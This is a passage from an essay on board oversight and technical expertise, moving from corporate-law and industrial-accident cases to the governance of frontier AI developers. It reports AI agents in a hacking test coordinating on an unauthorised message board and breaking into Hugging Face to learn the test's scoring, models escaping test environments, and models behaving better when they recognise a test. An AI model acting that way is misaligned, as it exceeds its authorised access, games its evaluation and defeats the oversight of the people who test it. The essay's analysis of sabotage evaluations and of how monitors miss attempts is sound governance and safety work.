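Dain Donelson worked on both the Nevada study and the critique of universal demand laws, and the two results are compatible. Universal demand laws only added a step to a kind of suit that was already rare, whereas Nevada removed liability, including in suits that shareholders bring on their own behalf. A large cut in liability may therefore affect behaviour even if a small procedural hurdle does not. Neither reform is a very good test of the *Caremark* duty, because Delaware's Supreme Court did not adopt it until 2006.

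Nevada has since become a popular alternative to Delaware. *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026) argues that Nevada law now almost rules out shareholder suits, because shareholders must allege intentional wrongdoing but cannot get the company records that might prove it. Under this competitive pressure, Delaware has relaxed its scrutiny of self-dealing, and Texas has copied part of Nevada's protection for directors. An AI developer whose board finds Delaware's duties too demanding could try to reincorporate elsewhere, so strict state law may have the least effect on the companies that most want to avoid it.

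### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

A regulator can hold individuals accountable without waiting for shareholders to sue. Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each bank must make a named person responsible for each important part of its business. The regime covers executives and the chairs of the board and of its audit and risk committees. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the person responsible for that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

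"Reasonable steps" is a much stricter standard than Delaware's, because regulators do not have to prove bad faith. If a director honestly misunderstood alarming reports, a British regulator could still ask whether a reasonable person in that job would have sought help to understand them. Naming one person also makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is handling a problem.

Such a regime is difficult to judge by the number of people it punishes, because few penalties could mean either that managers are taking more care or that regulators rarely pursue them. The regime also gives managers a reason to document every step they take, so it could produce unnecessary paperwork, just as *Caremark* can. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be to make the chair of the safety committee answerable to a regulator for taking reasonable steps to oversee the company's tests.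 The regulator would then need enough technical knowledge to decide which steps were reasonable.

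## What accident inquiries found about boards' technical knowledge

A regulator judging whether a director took reasonable steps has to find out what managers told that director. Inquiries into disasters at a refinery, a fuel depot and a coal mine examined similar questions, and all found leaders who were reassured by the wrong evidence.

### Texas City: a good record on the wrong risk

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel, as it is usually called, examined all five of BP's American refineries and the yearly safety reports that managers had sent to a committee of the board (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety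 Review Panel, 2007).

The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. BP had reduced its injury rate and took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

Minor injury rates and the risk of an explosion can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose a refinery cuts minor injuries from 40 a year to 30, while skipped inspections raise the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Expected deaths from explosions rise tenfold, from 0.015 to 0.15 a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there is no explosion, and the board sees only that injuries have fallen by a quarter.

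BP's committee did receive warnings. The report for 2001 described equipment failure as "a high risk issue for the company" and mentioned a major shutdown at Texas City. The report for 2004 found "no material improvement" in the widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules. But the reports also described what managers were doing about the problems, and most reports included good news about injuries. Even the report for 2005 noted that performance fitted BP's "historical improvement trend" if Texas City was excluded.

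In the report for 2002, managers promised to track overdue inspections and leaks, but neither figure appeared in the later reports to the committee. Leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. A director could have noticed the missing figures without being an engineer, but some technical knowledge would have helped in seeing why they mattered more than the injury rate.

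The committee did get one set of figures on process safety. Managers reported that major incidents involving the integrity of equipment had fallen from 63 in 2002 to 37 in 2003, and less serious ones from 477 to 402. The Baker Panel objected that such accidents are too infrequent for yearly trends to mean much. This objection seems too strong, since chance alone would not often produce falls this large if the incidents were independent. Two of the panel's other findings cast more doubt on the figures. Refineries probably failed to report some incidents, and managers combined the figures as they passed them up the company, so an improving average could hide a refinery that was getting worse.

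The injury rate also affected decisions. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told the head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". A senior safety executive later told the CSB that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injuries had fallen.

Some people at the refinery understood the danger. Its safety plan for 2005 included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But executives had asked for a 25% cut in the refinery's investment budget, and its manager won back less than half of the money cut. Better-informed directors could have made a difference only if they had also been willing to spend the money.

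The CSB found that no BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety. It recommended appointing a non-executive director with professional expertise in both and putting that person on the safety committee. The Baker Panel instead suggested, as best practice, that every director should clearly understand the main process safety issues and keep learning about them, and that at least one should be responsible for challenging how the company governs process safety. The panel adapted these suggestions from a British report on ordinary workplace safety by substituting the words "process safety", so they are informed opinion rather than tested results. It left BP's board to decide what further expertise it needed, but recommended that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years.

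BP added several directors with relevant backgrounds and had an outside expert advise the committee. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records that the agency accepted this in 2016 in place of the single expert it had asked for. The agency judged whether BP had met the recommendation's purpose, not whether accidents had become rarer.

The Baker Panel never met BP's board and saw only parts of some committee minutes. The panel could show what managers told the directors, but not whether the directors misunderstood the reports, trusted the managers' plans, or asked good questions and got poor answers.

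### Buncefield: reassuring audits

In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated with an industry group. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Begins In the Board Room* reports that the investigators considered leadership failures a major contributor. The tank-filling procedures were poor and staff did not follow them properly, even though independent auditors had checked them.

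Here the false comfort came from audits rather than injury rates. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure without finding out whether it works or whether the night shift uses it. The Baker Panel made the same criticism of BP's audits, which mainly checked that legally required systems were in place. Directors need working technical knowledge to ask what the auditor tested.

After Buncefield, regulators and companies formed the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG). Its principles (PSLG, 2009) call for at least one board member to be "fully conversant in process safety management", so that this person can advise the board on the state of the risks. This standard is higher than technical literacy, but it applies to only one director. The others can still defer to that director, a danger that the Baker Panel's version reduces by asking all directors to understand the main issues.

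The principles began as a voluntary commitment, but British inspectors now use them. HSE's *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022) lists the expert among the things inspectors should look for, but that expert can be a "board member/senior leader". A company could therefore satisfy inspectors with a knowledgeable manager and no knowledgeable director. That weakens the original idea, because a manager is less free to challenge the chief executive.

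The COMAH Competent Authority (2019), which regulates Britain's major hazard sites, tells its staff to use their legal powers where poor leadership underlies poor control of risks. It also considers leadership failures a legitimate subject for investigation after most incidents. This gives companies a reason to take the principles seriously. Carroll's *Two Decades After Buncefield, Leadership Remains the True Safety System* reports that every original signatory signed the principles again in 2025. This shows that companies still find the commitment acceptable, which could mean that it is useful or that it is easy to keep. Neither the regulator's policy nor the renewed signatures show that expert directors have prevented accidents.

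### Pike River: warnings that nobody asked to see

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, killing 29 men. In the *Organisational structure* chapter of its 2012 report, the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy noted that none of the directors seemed to have experience of underground coal mining. The two members of the board's safety committee had technical backgrounds, but neither had worked where methane is an everyday danger. The chairman, John Dow, had spent his career in metal mining, and Raymond Meyer was a professor and mechanical engineer.

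The board met monthly, and Dow thought it was getting good information about safety. The Royal Commission found that the statistics it received were mainly injury rates and time lost to accidents, as at BP. The board seems to have received nothing to show that the mine's ventilation and gas monitoring worked. Its safety committee was supposed to meet every six months but had not met for 13 months, apart from a discussion at a board meeting four days before the explosion.

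Two outside reviews in 2010 could have alerted the directors. One was by Hawcroft, a firm that assesses risks for insurers, which rated a methane explosion as "possible" and repeated its advice from the previous year that the mine needed a broad assessment of its main hazards. The board knew about this review, but nobody briefed the directors on it and Dow did not read it.

The other review began after a colleague told Dow of concerns about the mine. Dow spoke to a mining consultant, David Stewart, and referred him to a senior manager. Stewart visited the mine eight times and found serious problems with critical safety systems. Dow later asked him how the work had gone but did not ask for his reports. Dow told the inquiry that the reports were for the managers who had hired Stewart.

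Dow compared governance and management to church and state. He expected managers to bring problems to the board, and pointed out that they could talk to him at company dinners and barbecues. The Royal Commission rejected this view of a director's job. It said his attitude was to assume that things were under control unless somebody told him otherwise.

The board did question the mine's general manager about safety on 15 November. Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster* reports that the directors heard that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. In one five-day period the month before, methane had exceeded 5% of the air, about the level at which it can explode, six times. *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* (Barrett, 2011) reports that Dow had not known that methane often passed 5% or that people had bypassed safety devices.

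Someone who knew coal mines might have asked for the gas readings at that meeting. Dow's other omissions are harder to blame on a lack of expertise. He needed no training in mining to ask for a consultant's report, especially after helping to start the consultant's work. In line with this, the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy's governance chapter, *Improving corporate governance*, suggests that directors should understand the national standards for managing safety and get independent evidence that their company's system works, but it does not call for a coal expert on every mining board.

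### How far these cases can be generalised

The boards of BP and Pike River both lacked directors with the most relevant experience, but these two cases don't establish that inexperience contributed to the disasters. If, for example, 80% of boards in dangerous industries lacked such a director and this had no effect on accidents, two companies that had disasters would still both lack one 64% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8).

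Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. The Baker Panel admitted that it was reading BP's reports "with 20/20 hindsight". The directors had read about risks in many countries, and most of those risks played no part in the Texas explosion. That excuse is weaker for Pike River's directors, because the danger was an obvious one for a coal mine and the company had only one mine to watch.

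Inquiries seldom examine boards that understood the danger and failed anyway. The second Boeing suit offers limited evidence of such a board, since a panel blew off an airliner even though the safety committee was full of experienced engineers and manufacturers. If such cases are common, recommendations based on boards that lacked technical knowledge will overstate how much that knowledge protects against accidents.

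### New Zealand's duty to learn

When the mine exploded, New Zealand's law gave directors little reason to learn about safety. Prosecutors could charge a director only if the company had broken its own duty and the director had "directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in, or participated in" the failure. The Royal Commission saw a perverse effect in this, since directors of small companies, who often make daily decisions, could be prosecuted, while directors of large companies were safer because they left those decisions to managers.

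The Commission concluded that directors needed a legal duty of their own. It recommended only a review, because it had studied one mining disaster and the change would affect every company. New Zealand's *Health and Safety at Work Act 2015* then created the duty. It requires company officers to exercise due diligence, which includes taking reasonable steps to learn about safety matters and keep that knowledge up to date. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Health and Safety at Work Act duties* lists directors, partners and chief executives among the officers.

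The Act follows an Australian model under which officers are also expected to understand the hazards of their own business, provide enough resources to control them and verify that the controls work. A general course on workplace safety therefore wouldn't be enough for directors of a coal mine. According to Lawlink, a group of New Zealand law firms, officers can be liable even if their company has not broken the law. Officers can also breach the duty without acting in bad faith, as under Britain's regime for senior bankers.

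Some evidence suggests that duties of this kind influence directors. Philip James's review of research, which the HSE commissioned and the Royal Commission cited, concluded that legal requirements were among the most important influences on what directors did about safety. James thought the case for giving directors a positive duty was "strong, but not conclusive". Another reviewer, Frank Wright, preferred better training and an official code of practice. Britain had already tried voluntary guidance, and some companies ignored it.

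There is less evidence about the Act itself. The government wanted to cut serious injuries and deaths at work by at least 25% by 2020, but no one could tell from the national figures whether directors' knowledge had caused any change. New Zealand had also set up a new regulator in December 2013 and, according to *Disaster at Pike River* (2014), published governance guidelines for directors. The law article *The Health and Safety at Work Act 2015: The Myth of Increased Deterrence* is sceptical about the Act's effect on employers.

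The duty has at least got directors' attention. While Tony Gibson, a former chief executive of Ports of Auckland, awaited the outcome of his prosecution, Hesketh Henry's *Updated guidance IoD and WorkSafe release Health and Safety Governance* described officers' duties as "at the forefront of everyone's mind". Hesketh Henry is a law firm that sells advice on the subject, so it may have overstated the interest. Gibson's case is also an imperfect guide for independent directors, because a full-time chief executive can learn much more about a company's daily work than they can.

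### Expertise beside the board

Britain's nuclear site licences instead require the operator to have a committee of qualified people to advise it on safety, so the experts need not sit on the board. Such advisers are easier to recruit than expert directors, and the operator can consult several specialists.

The weak point is the link between the committee and the board. Pike River also had expert advice, from Hawcroft and Stewart, but it went to managers, and the chairman thought it should. BP's later arrangement handled this better because its outside expert advised the board's committee. Even then, directors need to know enough to recognise when the advice conflicts with what managers are telling them.

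It is hard to tell how much nuclear safety committees contribute to safety. Every licensed operator in Britain must have one, so researchers cannot compare similar British operators with and without a committee. A good safety record could equally be due to plant design, the inspectors or other licence conditions.

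## The boards of frontier AI developers and the rules they face

OpenAI's safety committee also sits outside the board that runs the business, but unlike Britain's nuclear safety committees, which only advise, it can stop the company from releasing a model. Anthropic's safety committee is part of the company's own board, and an outside trust chooses most of the directors. OpenAI's committee includes well-known AI researchers, while Anthropic's outside directors and trustees are mostly experienced leaders from other fields.

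### OpenAI's power to halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of this company but can appoint and remove all of its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who did not oppose the restructuring, confirms the foundation's control.

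The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Under the memorandum, it can order changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Without the power to halt a release, the committee could do little about a badly chosen threshold or a weak test. Suppose managers will release a model only if it fails at least 95% of its attempts at a dangerous hacking task, and a new model fails 97%. If the testers allowed an hour per attempt when a real attacker could spend days, the committee could hold the release until they repeated the test with more time. But it would do so only if a member thought to ask about the time limit, which takes working technical knowledge.

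OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after a group of staff assesses its risks and recommends safeguards. The committee can step in, but first it has to know that something is wrong. OpenAI said in September 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major new models, so the people who want to release a model also supply much of the committee's information about it.

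Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, is a foundation director and can attend the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

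Both men have technical expertise in the sense used here. Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied how attackers can get round a model's safeguards. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions, and later founded an organisation that tested models for dangerous abilities. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in 2024, Kolter's colleagues on it were a technology executive, a retired general and a lawyer. Because Kolter was the only AI researcher, the others had good reason to defer to him on technical questions. Now that Christiano has joined, the committee has two members who can each tell when the other is wrong on such questions.

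In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) bluntly explained why he accepted the seat. He thinks AI systems may soon automate AI research, which could make them far more capable within months. Developers train their AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, and he fears this could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a combined risk of about 11% in the second and third years if nothing goes wrong in the first (1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.96), so he expects the annual risk to grow. He called the numbers a statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

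Christiano also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. A director who says that publicly on joining is unlikely to approve whatever managers propose. He may still share some of their assumptions because he used to work at OpenAI, and colleagues who think his risk estimates are far too high may discount his warnings about ordinary problems. He advised outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that test, his appointment is promising but is not evidence that OpenAI's models are safer.

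Outsiders will struggle to apply the test to the committee. Aprill points out that the law does not require OpenAI to publish much about its governance. If the committee has never halted a release, its members may have found nothing worth halting, managers may have fixed problems to avoid a confrontation, or the committee may have missed something.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

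Those directors had technical knowledge. They included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They also had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. But they could not run the company without the support of the people who built its models and paid for them, and within days Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the decision.

The 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the directors acted over a breakdown in trust rather than AI safety. Yet a committee that blocked a valuable release could meet the same resistance. The committee's written right to halt a release should help, since delaying a product is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive, and members can point to a power that OpenAI accepted in advance. If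 a chief executive defied the committee, though, the foundation's remaining options would include dismissal, which failed in 2023.

The board's complaint about candour points to a different weakness. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Even an expert can't assess a product without knowing about it, so technical knowledge on the board is of little use if managers can withhold information.

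### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

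OpenAI's safety committee already had an expert chair and, since October 2025, the authority to change safety procedures, presumably including how tests are isolated. It is unclear whether its members knew that OpenAI planned to run so many agents at once, whether they had asked how the company would contain them, or how soon managers told them of the attack. METR studied only the agents' behaviour, so its findings do not answer these questions. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's later safety measures, if any, the committee ordered.

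Christiano joined two months after the break-in. He cited "recent incidents" as evidence that agents might really undermine human control, but he did not say in his statement that OpenAI appointed him in response to the break-in. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the court agrees, it will be harder to argue that no director could have known what to ask. The suit may also reveal documents showing what the committee heard. Until then, the break-in is weak evidence for or against requiring expertise. Like the second Boeing suit, it shows that a safety committee chaired by an expert did not prevent a serious failure, but it does not show whether a less expert committee would have done worse.

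The break-in shows that power over releases covers only part of the danger, because these agents did their damage during a test, before any decision about release. A committee that waits for test results could miss the risks of running the tests, so its members need to ask about models the company uses only internally.

Developers besides OpenAI have this problem too. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from tests and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed an incident in which a model went beyond its test environment.

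### Anthropic's trust, founders and directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held them before the company went public in November 2026, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with a special class of shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. Palazzolo's chart of the company's leaders, *Anthropic*, lists her as working at Spark Capital. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It had chosen Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

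The trust's remaining seat had been empty since May, when the software executive Jay Kreps resigned. When all four of the trust's seats were filled, the directors it chose could outvote the others four to three. The vacancy meant that a disagreement between the two groups would have ended in a tie, which the chief executive could break under the company's rules at the time. So for at least five months, the trust's directors could not overrule management on their own.

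Going public gave the founders a different kind of control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, or about 1.7 billion in all. He also reports that the 847 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund are about 5% of the company, which would put the founders' combined stake at roughly a tenth.

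The founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their joint company for 90 days. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to cast it, it is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that after the special vote ends, directors will serve three-year terms, with only about a third up for election each year. This would protect directors who delay a profitable model from impatient shareholders, but it would protect complacent directors equally.

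Founders who control a company can override their board even if every director is an expert. Anthropic's trust is meant to prevent that. It can remove the directors it elects, and its special share has no expiry date. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees might refuse, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, but they also own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed.

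It is less clear who at Anthropic can stop a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving the board that decision. The board could presumably insist on deciding, since it appoints the chief executive. But managers could dispute this implied right more easily than the written one that OpenAI's memorandum gives its committee.

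Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. KSL also reports that Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules because the trust elects most of the board. Such companies may include non-independent directors on their nominating committees, and Anthropic has used this exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. A manager therefore helps choose candidates for some seats on the board that oversees managers, although the trust has the final say over its own four seats.

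### How much the directors and trustees know about AI

Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust is meant to have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The trust has one empty seat and four trustees, who cover most of that list. Lichtenberg describes the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as the head of a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine as the head of a think tank on national security. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July 2026, ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel prize for research on banks. The newest trustee is Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

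None of the four became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That seems fair, although the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and choosing a good expert takes less knowledge than being one. Trustees from outside the field may, however, judge candidates by their fame.

Stubbs comes closest to having the missing expertise. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs uses AI tools every day and has written about how hard it is to reproduce research when a model gives different answers to the same question. Anyone who interprets safety tests faces a similar difficulty. A physicist who has spent decades separating faint signals from equipment errors may also be good at spotting a weak test, even without having built a model.

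The table below lists the backgrounds of board members that companies and news reports have described. "None disclosed" means that these descriptions mention no work on building or testing AI models, though the person may still know about them.

| Person | Role | Background | Work on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Chair of OpenAI's safety committee | Professor of machine learning | Research on attacks and defences |
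| Paul Christiano | Member of OpenAI's safety committee | AI alignment researcher | Research on training and testing models |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Physician-scientist, chief executive of Novartis | None disclosed |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, former White House official | None disclosed |
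| Reed Hastings | Anthropic's lead independent director | Co-founder of Netflix | None disclosed |
| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic director before the share offering | Investor at Spark Capital | None disclosed |
| Neil Shah | Chair of Anthropic's trust | Global health and charity evaluation | None disclosed |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | National security policy | None disclosed |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Economist and central banker | None disclosed |
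| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Physicist | Uses AI in research and advised Harvard on it |
| Members not named | Committees promised by Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Anthropic's safety committee looks weaker than OpenAI's on this measure, but its members have more relevant experience than the last column suggests. Anthropic says that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That work requires asking whether a trial was large enough, whom it left out and what the company should do if patients were harmed. Liddell has been the finance chief of three large companies, including International Paper, so he has long worked with outside auditors and knows how managers deal with them. In the experiments on audit committees, knowledge of auditing mattered more than knowledge of accounting.

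Analogies from medicine can also mislead. A model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, which a drug in a trial does not do. A director who relied on experience with medicines might therefore be reassured by a long series of clean results that an AI evaluator would distrust. Training could close this gap, because Narasimhan already knows how to question evidence and would mainly have to learn how models differ from drugs.

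The managers on Anthropic's board probably know more about its models than the other directors do. Dario Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company, and all seven co-founders came from OpenAI. When the safety committee doubts a test, the most knowledgeable person present may be the chief executive, whose judgement the committee is supposed to check. The committee could hire its own adviser, or the trust could fill an empty seat with somebody who has evaluated models.

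### Independence on paper and in practice

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors. But they have looser ties to the company. The founders helped choose the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker, and trustees have since elected their own successors. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

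In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced his decisions as a trustee. But if trustees can move straight into senior posts at the company, some may hesitate to upset the people who would hire them. A waiting period of a year or two would reduce this problem, but it would also put off some good candidates.

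Stubbs had a different kind of tie to Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he advised Harvard's largest faculty on AI and helped it get access to leading models, including Anthropic's. This gave him no financial interest in Anthropic, and customers can be very critical of the companies they buy from.

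Christiano's tie to OpenAI is closer because he once worked there. OpenAI has mostly accepted such ties for the knowledge they bring, while Anthropic has mostly avoided them, even though this meant giving up that knowledge.

### Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia

The other four companies that signed the Accord do not exist mainly to build frontier models, so their boards have much else to oversee. Google's directors have to divide their time between AI safety reports and businesses such as advertising and search, and SpaceX's directors also have to oversee rockets. A separate safety committee would help more at these companies than at a pure AI developer, because its members could ignore the rest of the business.

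The founders of Google and Meta hold most of the votes at those companies, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has replaced his AI firm, xAI, among the Accord's companies. Directors at these companies can advise, object or resign, but a founder they oppose can usually replace them. None of the three has a body like Anthropic's trust, which chooses directors whom the founders cannot remove by themselves. Nvidia has no controlling founder. Its main business is selling chips to the other developers, so its committee will oversee fewer of the risks of releasing models to the public.

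### The Accord's four layers

The Accord describes four layers of control, which closely follow the way companies check their accounts.

| The Accord | Equivalent in financial reporting |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Managers' controls over the accounts |
| An internal team that checks whether those controls work | The internal audit department |
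| An external auditor or evaluator | The outside auditor |
| An independent committee of the board | The audit committee |

According to Mascellino, the first layer should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the Accord says governments might one day make these measures law.

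A familiar structure helps because directors who have sat on an audit committee already know to meet the auditor without managers present and to follow up each problem until somebody fixes it. But AI evaluators do not yet have the licences, detailed standards and inspections that financial auditors have, so a safety committee cannot assume that a clean report means what it would in accounting. Its members have to judge the quality of the evaluation themselves, so they need more technical knowledge than members of an audit committee do.

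The Accord requires the committee to be independent but sets no standard for what its members should know, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at least makes companies disclose whether they have a financial expert. Anthropic could therefore rely on its present committee, and another company could keep its promise by appointing an independent committee with no technical expertise.

### The timetable

The companies set dates for these promises in December 2026, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027.

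*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the Accord. This commitment is weaker than the others because a company that tried to hold the meeting and failed would not have violated it.

The order of the dates also makes it unlikely that the first meetings will achieve much. An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to examine a developer's controls, and the companies need not have minimum standards in place until the deadline by which the committees should meet. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Many committees will probably review a plan, a contract with an auditor and some newly written standards. They could still ask useful questions, such as what the auditor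 will be allowed to see and whether it can report to them directly.

The review is also limited by its focus on compliance with the Accord. A committee checking compliance will ask whether the company has a safety team, an auditor and a set of standards. It could answer yes to all three without discussing whether the company's newest model is dangerous. Audits gave leaders at BP and the Buncefield fuel depot the same kind of false reassurance. A committee of technically literate directors would be more likely to ask about the model itself, but the timetable doesn't require companies to train directors before the committee meets.

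The promise to hire auditors also comes from the companies rather than their committees. If managers choose the auditor, set its fee and decide whether to keep it, the auditor has a reason to please them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives these decisions to the audit committee, though in practice auditors still saw managers as a strong influence. A safety committee could ask for the same authority at its first meeting, without waiting for a change in the Accord.

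### What existing laws ask of boards

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers, as companies, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law sets qualifications for directors. The framework that SB 53 requires must describe the company's internal governance, but the company can decide what part its board plays.

One rule in SB 53 concerns directors. The largest developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. Boeing's board lacked this kind of channel before the 737 MAX crashes. It could bring directors a tester's objection that managers would have preferred to settle quietly, but the law does not require directors to understand the objection.

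The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, says more about boards. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta refused. Companies that accept its safety chapter promise to make somebody, such as a supervisory board or another independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They also promise to give those responsible enough staff, money and computing power, as well as access to information and knowledge.

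None of these three rules requires directors to have technical knowledge themselves, though one requires access to it. A committee could meet that standard by keeping an adviser on call, even if its members knew too little to recognise when they needed advice. European law is stricter with the customers of AI developers. A bank that uses one of their models must give its directors regular training in technology risks, but the code contains no such provision for the directors of the company that built the model.

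## What to require of directors: expertise, training and liability

Suppose a frontier AI developer wants a new model to help with its safety research. Staff test whether the model would deliberately do this work badly and tell the safety committee that it attempted no sabotage in 500 runs. Managers ask the committee to approve the plan. How much the committee learns from this result depends on its members' technical understanding.

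### What each level of understanding adds

A model can pass 500 tests and still occasionally attempt sabotage. If it does so in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts in 500 runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/500, or 0.6%. This is the 95% upper bound on the true rate, because at any higher rate testers would have seen at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. If the company runs the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.6% means 6,000 attempts a day. Testers would need about three million runs without an attempt to lower the bound to one attempt a day.

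A technically literate director doesn't need this formula. It is enough to ask what the testers counted as sabotage and how many attempts a day would be consistent with the result. Literacy also helps with vague wording. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain. A literate director would ask what probability each phrase stands for.

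The 0.6% figure assumes 500 separate, realistic tests and accurate marking, and a director with working technical knowledge would question these assumptions. Staff may have written only ten scenarios and run each one 50 times with small changes. If the model treats every version of a scenario alike, they have only ten separate tests, and the upper bound is 26%. Developers often use a second model to search the records for sabotage. If the second model notices only half of the attempts, the bound doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. A model that refuses a task has little chance to sabotage it, so if the tested model refused 200 of the 500 tasks, the bound rises from 0.6% to 1%.

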